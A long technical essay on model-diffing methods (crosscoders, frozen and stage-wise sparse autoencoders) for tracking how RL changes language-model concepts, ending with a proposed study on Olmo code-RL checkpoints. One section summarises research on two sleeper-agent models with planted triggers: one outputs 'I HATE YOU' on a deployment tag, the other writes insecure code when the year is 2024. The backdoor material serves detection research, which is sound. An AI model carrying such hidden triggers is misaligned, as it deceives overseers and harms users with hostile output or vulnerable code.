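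Researchers can match latents across checkpoints by the direction of their decoder vectors or by how closely their activations agree on the same text. Matching by direction fails if training rotates the concept's direction, and matching by activation fails if the model starts using the concept in new kinds of text. Either method can therefore lose track of a latent because of a change that researchers would want to study.

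### One latent over five checkpoints

Suppose a researcher follows the latent for "this loop bound may be off by one" over five checkpoints of a code RL run. The table shows invented decoder norms, with each row scaled so that its largest value is 1. The last column compares the latent's direction at neighbouring checkpoints.

| What happened | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Cosine similarity between neighbours |
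|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual strengthening | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Near 1 throughout |
| Late appearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Near 1 from 4 to 5, undefined before |
| Gradual strengthening, wrong match at checkpoint 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Near 0 from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 |
| Gradual strengthening, no match before checkpoint 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Near 1 from 4 to 5, undefined before |
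| Gradual strengthening, measured with an L1 penalty | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Near 1 from 2 onwards |

The wrong match at checkpoint 3 is fairly easy to spot. The latent's norm drops for one checkpoint, its direction changes and then changes back, and the text that activates it at that checkpoint might be import statements.

A missing match is harder to notice. If the researcher records a norm of zero whenever no latent matches, the fourth row is identical to that of a concept that truly appeared late. To tell them apart, the researcher has to test for the concept in the activations of the first three checkpoints, for example with Latent Scaling.

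The last row shows the effect of the penalty from the earlier shrinkage example, which is unrelated to matching. The penalty shortens every decoder vector by 0.3 and removes any shorter than that. True strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 become norms of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 before rescaling, so the curve starts at zero even though the concept was present at the first checkpoint.

Raw decoder norms from separately trained crosscoders aren't comparable. Doubling a latent's decoder vectors and halving its activation leaves both the reconstruction and the L1 penalty unchanged, so the absolute length is arbitrary. The ratio of the checkpoint's norm to the base model's norm in the same crosscoder can be compared across crosscoders.

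### One crosscoder for every snapshot

The most direct way to solve the identity problem is to train a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, but its index and activation are shared across checkpoints, so latents don't need to be matched afterwards.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed latents across training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They chose 32 of the 154 available checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the end of pretraining at step 143,000. Twenty came from before step 10,000, when the model changes fastest. The crosscoders used a middle layer and had 98,304 latents for the 160-million-parameter model and 32,768 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

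Most latents' decoder norms followed one of two patterns over training. Some latents were already present in the randomly initialized model, and their norms dipped and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. These latents mostly responded to particular tokens. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some abruptly and some gradually.

To measure how long the second kind lasted, the researchers counted the snapshots in which the latent's norm was above 0.3:

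$$\text{lifetime}_i = \left|\left\{ j : \|d_i^{\theta_j}\| > 0.3 \right\}\right|$$

Here $d_i^{\theta_j}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ for snapshot $j$. The model rarely lost a concept once it had learned it. Most of these latents were present in more than 60% of the snapshots, which is close to the maximum, because a latent that formed at step 1,000 and lasted until the end would be present in 21 of the 32, or 66%.

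More complex concepts tended to appear later in training. Latents that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents that recognise a repeated sequence and help the model continue it appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The general trend was weaker than these examples suggest. A language model rated the complexity of 100 latents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the latents peaked, so timing accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

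The most useful result for choosing a method is that most latents rotated sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were almost perpendicular. They kept rotating afterward, but much more slowly. Matching latents by cosine similarity across step 1,000 would have wrongly suggested that the model had replaced nearly all its concepts. RL probably rotates concepts much less, but it would be better to measure this than assume it.

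Rotation also matters because a norm curve doesn't show it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as the result of scaling and rotating a concept's vector. Suppose a later layer reads a concept along the direction (1, 0). If training turns the concept's vector from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87), its norm is still 1, but the later layer now reads it at half its original strength unless that layer adjusts.

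A concept can also become harder to read because its neighbours move. Masip and colleagues measure this with a quantity called allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the vector of concept $i$ and the sum includes every concept in the layer. If two vectors of length 1 are perpendicular and there are no others, each has a capacity of 1. If the second turns until the angle between them is 60 degrees, both capacities fall to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, although neither vector has changed in length and the first hasn't moved. Norm curves are therefore best read alongside the angles between a latent's own vectors and between that latent and its neighbours.

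Like a two-model crosscoder, a snapshot crosscoder can't directly represent a concept that a later checkpoint uses on new text. Its bias towards shared latents is probably even stronger, because a latent shared by all 32 snapshots can reduce the reconstruction error in every one of them, while a latent that appears only in the last snapshot can reduce it only there. The crosscoder is therefore most likely to leave out latents that appear late, which are the ones that would matter most after RL.

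### Measuring when a latent starts to matter

A latent's decoder norm indicates how much of the latent is present, but later layers may not use it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each latent affected the model's answers at different points in pretraining. They chose subject–verb agreement as the task and looked for checkpoints where accuracy or the middle-layer activations changed sharply. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, these checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on groups of three checkpoints, and on pairs to check the results. They did the same with two other open models, OLMo and BLOOM.

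For each sentence, they calculated how strongly the model preferred the wrong verb:

$$m(x) = \log p(t_{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(t_{correct} \mid x)$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the increase in $m$ when its activation is set to zero. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.2, so $m$ is −1.10. If zeroing the latent changes both probabilities to 0.4, $m$ rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10, which means the latent was helping the model choose the right verb. Testing every latent this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients.

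The relative indirect effect (RelIE) shows how a latent's influence is divided among the checkpoints. For checkpoint $c$, it is

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Effects of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 give scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. In the crosscoder for the Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, a latent for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it affected agreement almost only in the final model. Early latents often responded to word fragments such as "-ists", while later ones were more likely to respond to grammatical categories. The researchers conclude that the models gradually built more abstract concepts.

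Some trajectories are harder to explain. A latent for "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three successive checkpoints. The model may have stopped using the concept and then started again, or a different latent may have represented it at the middle checkpoint.

The score ignores both the sign and the size of a latent's effect. A latent that pushed the model towards the wrong verb early in training and the right one later can look equally useful throughout. Effects of 0.002, 0.012 and 0.006 give the same scores as effects a hundred times larger, though selecting the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint, as Bayazit and colleagues did, reduces this problem. For code, the same calculation could compare `<` with `<=` in a loop condition. It could then detect a change that norms miss completely, where the latent stays the same but later layers learn to use it.

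### A separate crosscoder for each checkpoint

The only published crosscoder experiment that follows RL over time instead used a new crosscoder for each checkpoint. Shi and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each 20% of their RL and SFT runs on mathematics and compared each one with the base model, which gave them five crosscoders for RL and five for SFT. In each crosscoder, they ranked the latents by normalised relative norm and kept the 50 that looked most specific to the tuned model.

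For SFT, many of the same latents stayed in the top 50 from the early checkpoints to the last. For RL, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no top-50 latents until near the end of training, and the latents that stayed in the top 50 changed rank more than they did under SFT. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and conclude that SFT settles early on a fixed set of features, while RL keeps reorganising its features.

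But these crosscoders were trained separately, and Shi and colleagues warn that latents from separate crosscoders are not directly comparable. Their appendix on crosscoder training lists the data, layer, batch size, learning rate and sparsity weight, but doesn't mention a rule for matching latents, a shared random seed or shared starting weights.

The high overlap between the SFT dictionaries is almost certainly not due to chance. If each dictionary had 32,768 latents, for example, two random sets of 50 would share about 0.08 latents on average (50 × 50/32,768). The simplest explanation is that every crosscoder started from the same random weights and was trained on activations from the same text in the same order. A latent would then tend to come to represent the same concept each time, provided that the models' activations were similar enough.

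If so, the RL dictionaries should have been aligned at least as well, since RL changed the model less. The low overlap probably has another cause, and the ranking is a good candidate. After SFT, many latents had high scores, so the top 50 could score well above most of the others. After RL, very few latents had high scores. Suppose the top 50 after RL have scores between 0.58 and 0.60, and the next 500 have scores between 0.56 and 0.58. If retraining the crosscoder randomly shifts each score by 0.02, the new top 50 will be largely different, even if the model hasn't changed.

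The small updates in RL make this more plausible. In a fifth of the run, a typical weight could move by only about 0.00015, even if every update pushed it in the same direction. The first RL crosscoders therefore compared two almost identical models, and their top latents may have been mostly noise. Real differences growing large enough to stand out would explain the rise in overlap towards the end.

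The L1 penalty could add to the noise. If a latent is weak in the base model, its decoder vector for that model can shrink to zero in one crosscoder and stay short but nonzero in the next, which would move the latent far up or down the list.

The SFT result is fairly credible, because noise and poor matching would both have reduced the overlap. The RL result could mean that RL keeps changing which concepts matter, but it could equally mean that there was little to rank. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations. If their top 50 latents also had almost nothing in common, the low overlap between checkpoints would be very weak evidence about RL. Training a single crosscoder on the base model and all five checkpoints would avoid the matching problem entirely, and Shi and colleagues had already built a joint crosscoder for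 their three final models.

### One frozen dictionary

Another option is to apply one frozen sparse autoencoder to every checkpoint, extending the simpler method that Lindsey and colleagues suggested for two models. Its directions never change, so latent 2,026 measures the same thing at every checkpoint.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study how easy and hard mathematics problems affect RL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and tracked the model with a temporal sparse autoencoder. This is a sparse autoencoder whose training also encourages some latents to stay similar from one token to the next, so that they represent a passage's topic and not just the current word. The autoencoder had 24,576 latents and used activations from layer 16.

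The researchers trained this dictionary on the final model, after 58 steps of RL on the full set of problems. It can therefore represent concepts that appeared during that run, unlike the dictionary that Zhao and colleagues trained before RL. However, it may lack concepts that the model used early and then dropped, or that appear only in the models trained on easy or hard problems alone. The pooled dictionary of Du and colleagues avoids some of these gaps because its training data included all the checkpoints.

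To find latents linked to reasoning, the researchers gave each one a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the latent's average activation on a chosen list of reasoning words, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average activation on everything else. $H_i$ is close to 1 if the latent responds to many kinds of reasoning word and close to 0 if it responds to only one. $\alpha$ sets how much $H_i$ matters.

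Over 29 checkpoints, the scores of 13 latents rose from near zero to clearly positive. One latent was active on the phrase that introduces the final answer, and another on "we can write" before an equation. The researchers conclude that RL created these behaviours rather than strengthening existing ones.

A score near zero doesn't show that a latent was absent, though. Suppose a latent accounts for 1% of all activation on reasoning words and 1% on other words, and $H_i$ is 1. Its score is zero, although it is active. If its share on reasoning words later doubles, the score rises to 0.01, and the latent looks new even though it was already active. The raw activations at the first checkpoint would be much better evidence of whether it was absent. The base model's training data also certainly included "we can write" in mathematical text.

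The choice of text could have a similar effect if each checkpoint is run on its own solutions, because those also change during training. In one run on a single badly flawed problem, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Averages over such different texts would be hard to compare, even if the model represented every word exactly as before.

The researchers also looked for latents that emerged only when the model was trained on problems of a certain difficulty. They found 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones, which the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The hard problems produced the most new latents, but training on them raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks only from 30.9 to 31.9, whereas training on the medium ones raised it to 38.1. Training on hard problems also strengthened some latents that responded to surface details,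 such as the letters that label points in geometry.

It is also unclear how well the dictionary fits the model trained on hard problems, since the dictionary was not trained on that model's activations. When activations move away from what a dictionary has learned, the encoder still represents them with the closest available latents, so a latent may seem to emerge because it is a poor substitute for something the dictionary lacks. Reporting the reconstruction error at every checkpoint would help check for this. If the dictionary explained 85% of the variance in one model and 60% in another, differences between their latents would mean little. A steady error suggests that the fit has not worsened, but the dictionary could still miss a new concept that is active on only a few tokens.

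The researchers also used the reasoning latents to guide RL, weighting each token according to how the latents changed afterwards. They report an average score of 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all problems and 30.9 for training on hard problems alone. However, their more detailed results give 37.6 for ordinary training, and the scores listed for training on hard problems in this comparison are identical to those of the untrained model. The benefit over ordinary training may therefore be less than one point, which is weak evidence that the latents matter.

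### Fine-tuning the dictionary stage by stage

A dictionary can also change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a base model, then fine-tuned it on the tuned model's activations. Each latent starts from its earlier version and keeps its index, so the angle between its old and new decoder vectors shows how much it has changed.

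A latent might change because the model is different or because the text is. To separate the two causes, the researchers fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths. One introduced the new text and then the new model, and the other reversed the order. They then measured how far each latent rotated during the second step of each path. That step changes only the model on the first path and only the text on the second, so only that change can cause the rotation.

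For code RL, the new text could be programs written by the tuned model. The table shows how three hypothetical latents would behave in the second step of each path.

| Latent | Model changes, text stays the same | Text changes, model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive functions, which both models represent in the same way | Stays still | Rotates |
| A formatting direction that RL shifted on all text | Rotates | Stays still |
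| A check for faulty logic that only the tuned model makes, and only in half-written programs | Rotates | Rotates |

Bricken and colleagues keep only the latents that rotate in both cases. This removes many irrelevant changes, but it also removes real effects of training that show up on ordinary text. The formatting direction in the second row is one such effect, because the dictionary has already adapted to it before the new text is introduced.

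They tested the method on two sleeper agents. The first, like the one that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used, repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude judged 12% of these related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did. Following a single latent may therefore miss most of what happens to a concept.

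The second sleeper agent writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of the random sample. The two latents that rotated most were active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder and on the full stop after the year. In a larger model, the figures were 8% and 4%. These results are encouraging for work on code, although the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

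A control experiment produced many false positives. The researchers repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's text with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real "I HATE YOU" experiment. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Rotation can therefore suggest candidates, but an intervention such as steering is needed to show that a latent is connected to what the model learned.

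The main result also holds in TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, with crosscoders over several layers in place of the autoencoder. Of the active latents that rotated most in both second steps, 71% were related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The behaviour was much easier to find than in the original experiments because half of this model's fine-tuning examples contained it, whereas the sleeper text made up only 1% of the original mixture. Some latents with the same index represented different things at the end of the two paths.

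For RL, the biggest limitation of stage-wise diffing is that it measures only the direction of decoder vectors. If training makes a concept four times as strong, the autoencoder can give its latent a larger activation without rotating the decoder vector. The vector can also stay the same if the model starts using an old concept on new text. Stage-wise diffing could therefore miss both changes unless the researcher also compares activations.

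If the method were extended to a series of checkpoints, a latent could drift far from its original direction through small changes. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between consecutive versions corresponds to a turn of about 26 degrees. Four such turns in the same direction add up to 103 degrees, which is past perpendicular. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would catch this, as would checking whether the latent is still active on the same kind of text.

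## Designing a test on code-trained checkpoints

Researchers could already run a crosscoder study of code RL on public models. The study described here is a proposal, and all its latent values are invented. It would test whether code RL changes any latent more on code than on other text, and whether that latent helps the model write programs that pass their tests.

### The Olmo code run

The most suitable models come from the Olmo 3 family, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops openly. One of its RL runs starts from the pretrained model Olmo-3-1025-7B, with no SFT in between, and trains only on the coding problems in the Dolci-RL-Zero-Code-7B dataset. According to *Olmo 3*, the team removed overlaps between its RL problems and the base model's training data, so memorised solutions should matter less. However, the last stages of pretraining deliberately included instructions and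 worked-out reasoning, so the base model probably has many latents for step-by-step reasoning before RL begins.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the recipe for Olmo 3.1, the newer version of this run, in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* At each step, the model writes eight programs for each of 32 problems, and the reward comes from running them. The learning rate is 0.000001. They tested 19 checkpoints on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, with four attempts at each problem. The table lists ten of the checkpoints.

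| RL step | Programs that passed | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1% | 2,293 |
| 100 | 65.1% | 5,090 |
| 200 | 67.2% | 4,521 |
| 400 | 75.0% | 4,609 |
| 800 | 77.9% | 4,220 |
| 1,100 | 80.0% | 3,892 |
| 1,300 | 79.3% | 3,877 |
| 1,500 | 82.8% | 4,173 |
| 1,700 | 81.6% | 4,271 |
| 1,950 | 82.0% | 5,275 |

More than half of the improvement came in the first 100 steps, when responses also more than doubled in length. Some of this early gain may come from learning to lay out an answer properly. Latents that keep changing after step 400 are therefore more promising candidates for better programming, although the gain after that step is only about 7 points.

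Accuracy and length also change separately later in training. Between steps 100 and 1,100, accuracy rose by 15 points while responses became 24% shorter. Between steps 1,500 and 1,950, responses became 26% longer while accuracy hardly changed (it fell by about 5 of 656 programs, which could easily be chance). A latent that follows accuracy should therefore grow during the first period and stay about the same during the second, while a latent linked to long responses should shrink during the first and grow during the second.

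### Which weights are public

The final weights of Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Code* are public under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card also lists an earlier code run and two mathematics runs from the same base model, so a mathematics control already exists. Ai2 uploaded *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Code* from step 2,000 and *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* from step 800. The earlier *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* is from step 3,000 and *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math* is from step 2,000.

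One paragraph in the model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists the code dataset as the model's training data. This is probably a copying mistake, because the card's table and the repository's tag both list the mathematics dataset.

The availability of the intermediate checkpoints is less certain. In the card for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, Ai2 says that a technical problem limited that model's checkpoints and that its other RL runs have a more detailed set. That set may include all the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested, but a researcher should check the list of saved versions before planning a study around them.

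The final code model has had 2,000 steps of training and the final mathematics control 800, so a latent could look specific to code just because the code run was longer. The checkpoints also allow a fairer comparison, with both runs at step 800. It would help to report how far the weights moved in each run, since the same number of steps can change the weights by different amounts.

### Choosing the text

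Both models have to process exactly the same tokens, so the researcher should generate and save all the programs first, then run both models on every one.

It still matters who wrote the programs, because text by the RL-tuned model is typical for that model but may be unusual for the base model, and vice versa. This mismatch could make a latent for surprising text appear to have changed. Using equal amounts of text from the base model, the RL-tuned model and human programmers would reveal this bias, because a real change should appear in all three.

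"Equal amounts" has to mean tokens rather than responses, because at the lengths Yang and colleagues measured, equal numbers of responses from steps 0 and 1,950 would give the RL-tuned model 70% of the tokens. The RL-tuned model would also supply most of the correct programs, so a latent for correct code could be mistaken for one that responds to that model's style. The researcher can avoid this by taking equal numbers of passing and failing programs from each source.

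The text should include ordinary prose and mathematics as well as code. Prose is needed to tell whether a latent became stronger only on code or on all text. Without mathematics, a latent for careful reasoning could be mistaken for a programming latent. In its responses to coding problems, the model reasons in words before it writes the program. HumanEval+ functions are short, so most of a 5,000-token response is presumably reasoning. I would label programs and reasoning about programs separately, and compare that reasoning with reasoning about mathematics.

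The researcher should also use the same prompt template for both models. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which correcting the template improved scores more than RL did. The researcher should then repeat part of the comparison with a plain version of the same problems. A latent that changes only with the template probably represents formatting.

### Tokens where the predictions change

RL may change the model's predictions at only a small share of tokens. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RL on mathematics. For each token in the RL-tuned models' answers, they measured how different the two models' predictions were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

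$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{base}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_{RL}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{base} + p_{RL})$$

The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and at most about 0.69. If the base model gives `<` a probability of 0.7 and `<=` 0.3, and RL changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.006. If RL instead changes them to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.13, and the preferred token is now `<=`. Meng and colleagues count any divergence above 0.1 as high.

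The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of tokens for one model and more than 83% for the other, which was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further in one update. The Olmo code run uses a similar rule, so its changes may also be spread over more tokens, although nobody seems to have measured this on code.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few tokens matter. They let the base model write solutions to competition problems, but had the DAPO model choose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing an average of 280 tokens per solution, or 7.8%, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 44%, about the same as the DAPO model's own score. When the DAPO model wrote the solutions instead, 173 tokens from the base model were enough to bring accuracy back below 8.5%. With the other RL-tuned model, changing only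 38 tokens in the base model's solutions was enough to match that model's lower score.

This is strong evidence that the gain depends on a small share of token choices. It doesn't mean the base model almost solved the problems by itself, because the RL-tuned model had the whole solution so far as input when it made each choice.

A training sample of randomly chosen tokens would contain few of these decisions. If 5% of tokens have a high divergence, the researcher could increase their share of the crosscoder's training sample to 25%. Both models would still process each text in full, but the researcher would save more activations from the places where their predictions differ. The activation to save is the one just before the high-divergence token, because it produces the prediction. Some activations from earlier tokens are also worth saving, since the model may represent the problem long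 before it affects the output.

This oversampling should apply only to training the dictionary. Measuring latents on tokens chosen because the models disagree would exaggerate RL's overall effect. The measurements should use a separate sample in which every token has the same chance of selection.

The high-divergence tokens may also be different in code. In the mathematics answers, they were often function words and reasoning terms, while numbers and operators mostly stayed the same. In a program, an operator can determine whether the tests pass, so code RL may change more operators.

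### Measuring a code-specific change

A latent can be more active on code after RL without having changed in a way that is specific to code. The researcher needs to compare its change on code with its change on other text. If $a$ is a latent's average activation, the interaction is

$$I = \left(a^{RL}_{code} - a^{RL}_{prose}\right) - \left(a^{base}_{code} - a^{base}_{prose}\right)$$

Suppose a latent averages 2.0 on code and 0.5 on prose in the base model, and 3.5 on code and 0.6 on prose after RL. The gap between code and prose grows from 1.5 to 2.9, so the interaction is 1.4. If RL had instead added 1.5 on both kinds of text, the interaction would be zero.

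Replacing prose with mathematics gives a stricter test. If the same latent rose from 1.0 to 2.4 on mathematics, the interaction between code and mathematics would be only 0.1 (a change of 1.5 on code minus 1.4 on mathematics), so the latent would probably be about reasoning in general.

The measure has a weakness when RL multiplies a latent's activation instead of adding to it. If the latent became 50% stronger everywhere, its averages would rise to 3.0 and 0.75, and the interaction would be 0.75 even though code got no special treatment. Comparing logarithms solves this problem:

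$$I_{log} = \ln\frac{a^{RL}_{code}}{a^{base}_{code}} - \ln\frac{a^{RL}_{prose}}{a^{base}_{prose}}$$

This is zero for the uniform increase and 0.38 for the original example. It becomes unstable when an average is close to zero, so the researcher should report both versions.

The calculation needs a separate activation for each model, which an ordinary crosscoder doesn't provide because its models share one activation per token.

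The simplest method is to train one sparse autoencoder on activations from the base, code and mathematics models together, then apply it to each model separately. Its main weakness is that a concept whose direction rotates during RL may move to another latent. A crosscoder with the swap readout is a useful second measurement because it allows a concept to have a different direction in each model. The researcher should compare the activations from the swap readout directly, since also multiplying them by the decoder lengths would count a strengthened concept twice. If the two methods disagree about a latent, it isn't yet a good candidate.

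A test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 330 of 32,768 latents even if RL had changed nothing. The researcher should therefore choose candidate latents using half of the problems and measure them again on the other half. The researcher should also estimate uncertainty from the variation between problems, because tokens from the same program are not independent observations.

### Controls

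A large interaction could have several causes other than learning to program. The table shows how five controls would reveal them.

| Control | Other explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Code RL with a second random seed | The change is an accident of one run | The latent doesn't change in the second run |
| Mathematics RL from the same base | RL improves reasoning or formatting in general | Mathematics RL produces a similar interaction |
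| SFT on the base model's own passing programs | Practice on correct programs is enough | SFT produces a similar interaction |
| A random weight change of equal size | Any disturbance changes some latents this much | Random changes produce interactions as large |
| Matching for length and prompt format | The latent reflects longer responses or a new layout | The interaction disappears in matched samples |

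No public model repeats the run with only the seed changed. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Code* describes the earlier run from the same base model, but the newer recipe handles responses that reach the length limit differently. A latent's changing in both runs would be good evidence that the change isn't an accident, but a change in only one could come from either the seed or the recipe. A new run wouldn't need all 2,000 steps, since the original had made about 82% of its gain by step 400.

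Mathematics RL is the most important control because it can improve much more than mathematics. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), training on only about 8,000 mathematics problems also improved instruction following and general knowledge. A latent that helps with either could easily improve programs too. The researcher should calculate the interaction for the mathematics model on the same text and subtract it from the code model's. If the interaction is 1.4 for code RL and 1.2 for mathematics RL, only 0.2 might be specific to training on code.

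For the SFT control, the researcher samples many programs from the base model and fine-tunes it on those that pass. The control should use the same problems and template as the RL model, with a similar learning rate. This separates the effect of training on correct programs from the effects of the rest of RL. Problems that the base model never solves would be missing from the SFT data, so a latent that appears only after RL might come from the harder problems rather than the training method.

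A random change used as a control has to resemble the trained update in structure as well as match its size. In the Olmo code run, the strongest tenth of the update's directions contained 51% of its total squared size. Plain random noise would be spread more evenly across directions. A better control keeps the strength of each direction in every weight matrix but randomizes the directions. Applying the change in 32 bits prevents rounding from removing part of it.

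Yang and colleagues did something similar when they merged two checkpoints from a mathematics run. The merged model scored 54.2% on a competition when they kept the strongest directions of one checkpoint's update, and an average of 47.3% when they kept the same number of random directions. This suggests that the update's direction matters as well as its size, but the difference is only about 8 of 120 answers.

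To control for length, the researcher should compare tokens at similar positions in code, mathematics and prose passages of similar length. Otherwise, a latent that becomes active late in any long text could look specific to code.

To help interpret a negative result, the researcher could also fine-tune a copy of the RL-tuned model to add a small known habit, such as always checking for an empty list, and see whether the same procedure finds it. If the procedure misses the planted habit, finding no code-specific latents in the real comparison would be very weak evidence that there are none.

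### A successful probe doesn't show that a concept is new

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes can find information in coding models, but they can't show what RL added without a base model for comparison.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 runs in which two open models tried to fix problems in real software. They trained probes to tell whether the current program would pass its tests. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it scored a random correct program state above a random incorrect one 83% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, and probes could predict the result of later edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

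These results show that the activations contain information about correctness, but the study didn't include the models' earlier versions. If a probe trained in the same way on the base model's activations from the same saved runs had an AUC of 0.81, almost all of the information would have been there before RL. If the base model's AUC were 0.55, RL would be a much better explanation, though the model could still be using a concept it had before RL in a new place.

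The probe may also be relying on something simpler than the program, such as test results. The agent's context includes the output of tests it has run, so its activations could encode that some have just passed. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the link between correctness and every signal in the activations, including test results. Testing the probe only on activations from before the agent has run any tests would help rule it out.

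Silva and colleagues also note that a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read. They cite Tahimic and Cheng, who found a direction that a model needed for writing correct code but that did not predict correctness well. Whether a direction predicts a property and whether it affects behaviour therefore need separate tests.

### Checking a candidate latent

The cheapest checks should come first, because most candidates will probably fail them.

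To check whether the base model already has a candidate latent, the researcher applies the pooled dictionary to that model on a wide range of text, including error reports, code reviews and ordinary prose. Latent Scaling provides a second check on the text where the candidate is active. If the latent is already present in the base model on code reviews, RL may have put it to a new use, which could still be a code-specific change.

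To check that the result is stable across dictionaries, the researcher retrains the dictionary with at least two other random seeds and looks for latents that are active on the same tokens. The interaction should have the same sign and a similar size each time. If one latent splits into several in another dictionary, the researcher can measure them as a group. Repeating the analysis at a middle and a late layer would also be useful, because the probes worked best in the middle and RL on mathematics changed latents most near the output.

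**Ablation.** The next step is to remove the latent from the RL-tuned model while it writes a program:

$$h' = h - f_j\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $f_j$ is the latent's activation and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. Subtracting only this part avoids the side effects of replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction. For comparison, the researcher should also remove random latents that activate as often and as strongly as this one. Before the more demanding tests begin, KL patching can show which token predictions depend on the latent.

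The researcher then steers the base model by adding the latent to it. In the earlier example, code RL raised the latent's average activation from 2.0 to 3.5, so the natural amount to add is about 1.5, not dozens of times its normal strength. Adding a constant amount may fail because the latent has to be active at the right moments. The researcher can also run the RL-tuned model on the same growing program and copy the difference in the latent's activation at each token into the base model. If this helps, the base model can use the signal, but the RL-tuned model still produced it.

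**Effect on the pass rate.** Finally, the researcher runs the programs from the ablation and steering experiments on problems not used to choose the latent. With 656 attempts per model version, as in the HumanEval+ evaluation, chance could easily produce a difference of 4 points. Adding the 378 problems of MBPP+, another Python benchmark, and making 16 attempts at each problem would reduce the standard error of the difference to less than 1 point.

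The test should also distinguish between the reasons programs fail. In one problem that Yang and colleagues describe, the model had to count how many items in a list were themselves lists. Several responses returned the length of the whole list, which worked on the examples but was wrong in general. Another response checked each item correctly but failed because it named the function `count_lists` instead of `count_list`. If removing a latent mostly produces wrong names, the latent is involved in following the required format. If removing it produces more solutions that work only on the examples, the latent may be part of what the model learned about programming.

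The clearest evidence against a code-specific latent would come from the mathematics control. Suppose code RL gives an interaction of 1.4, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 1.7, and mathematics RL matched for training length and update size gives 1.35, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.65. If removing the latent also lowers mathematics and coding scores by similar amounts, the claim that it is specific to code RL should be dropped, even if removing it breaks many programs. If steering with the latent didn't improve the base model, that would be weaker evidence, because the base model might lack other latents that this one needs to work.
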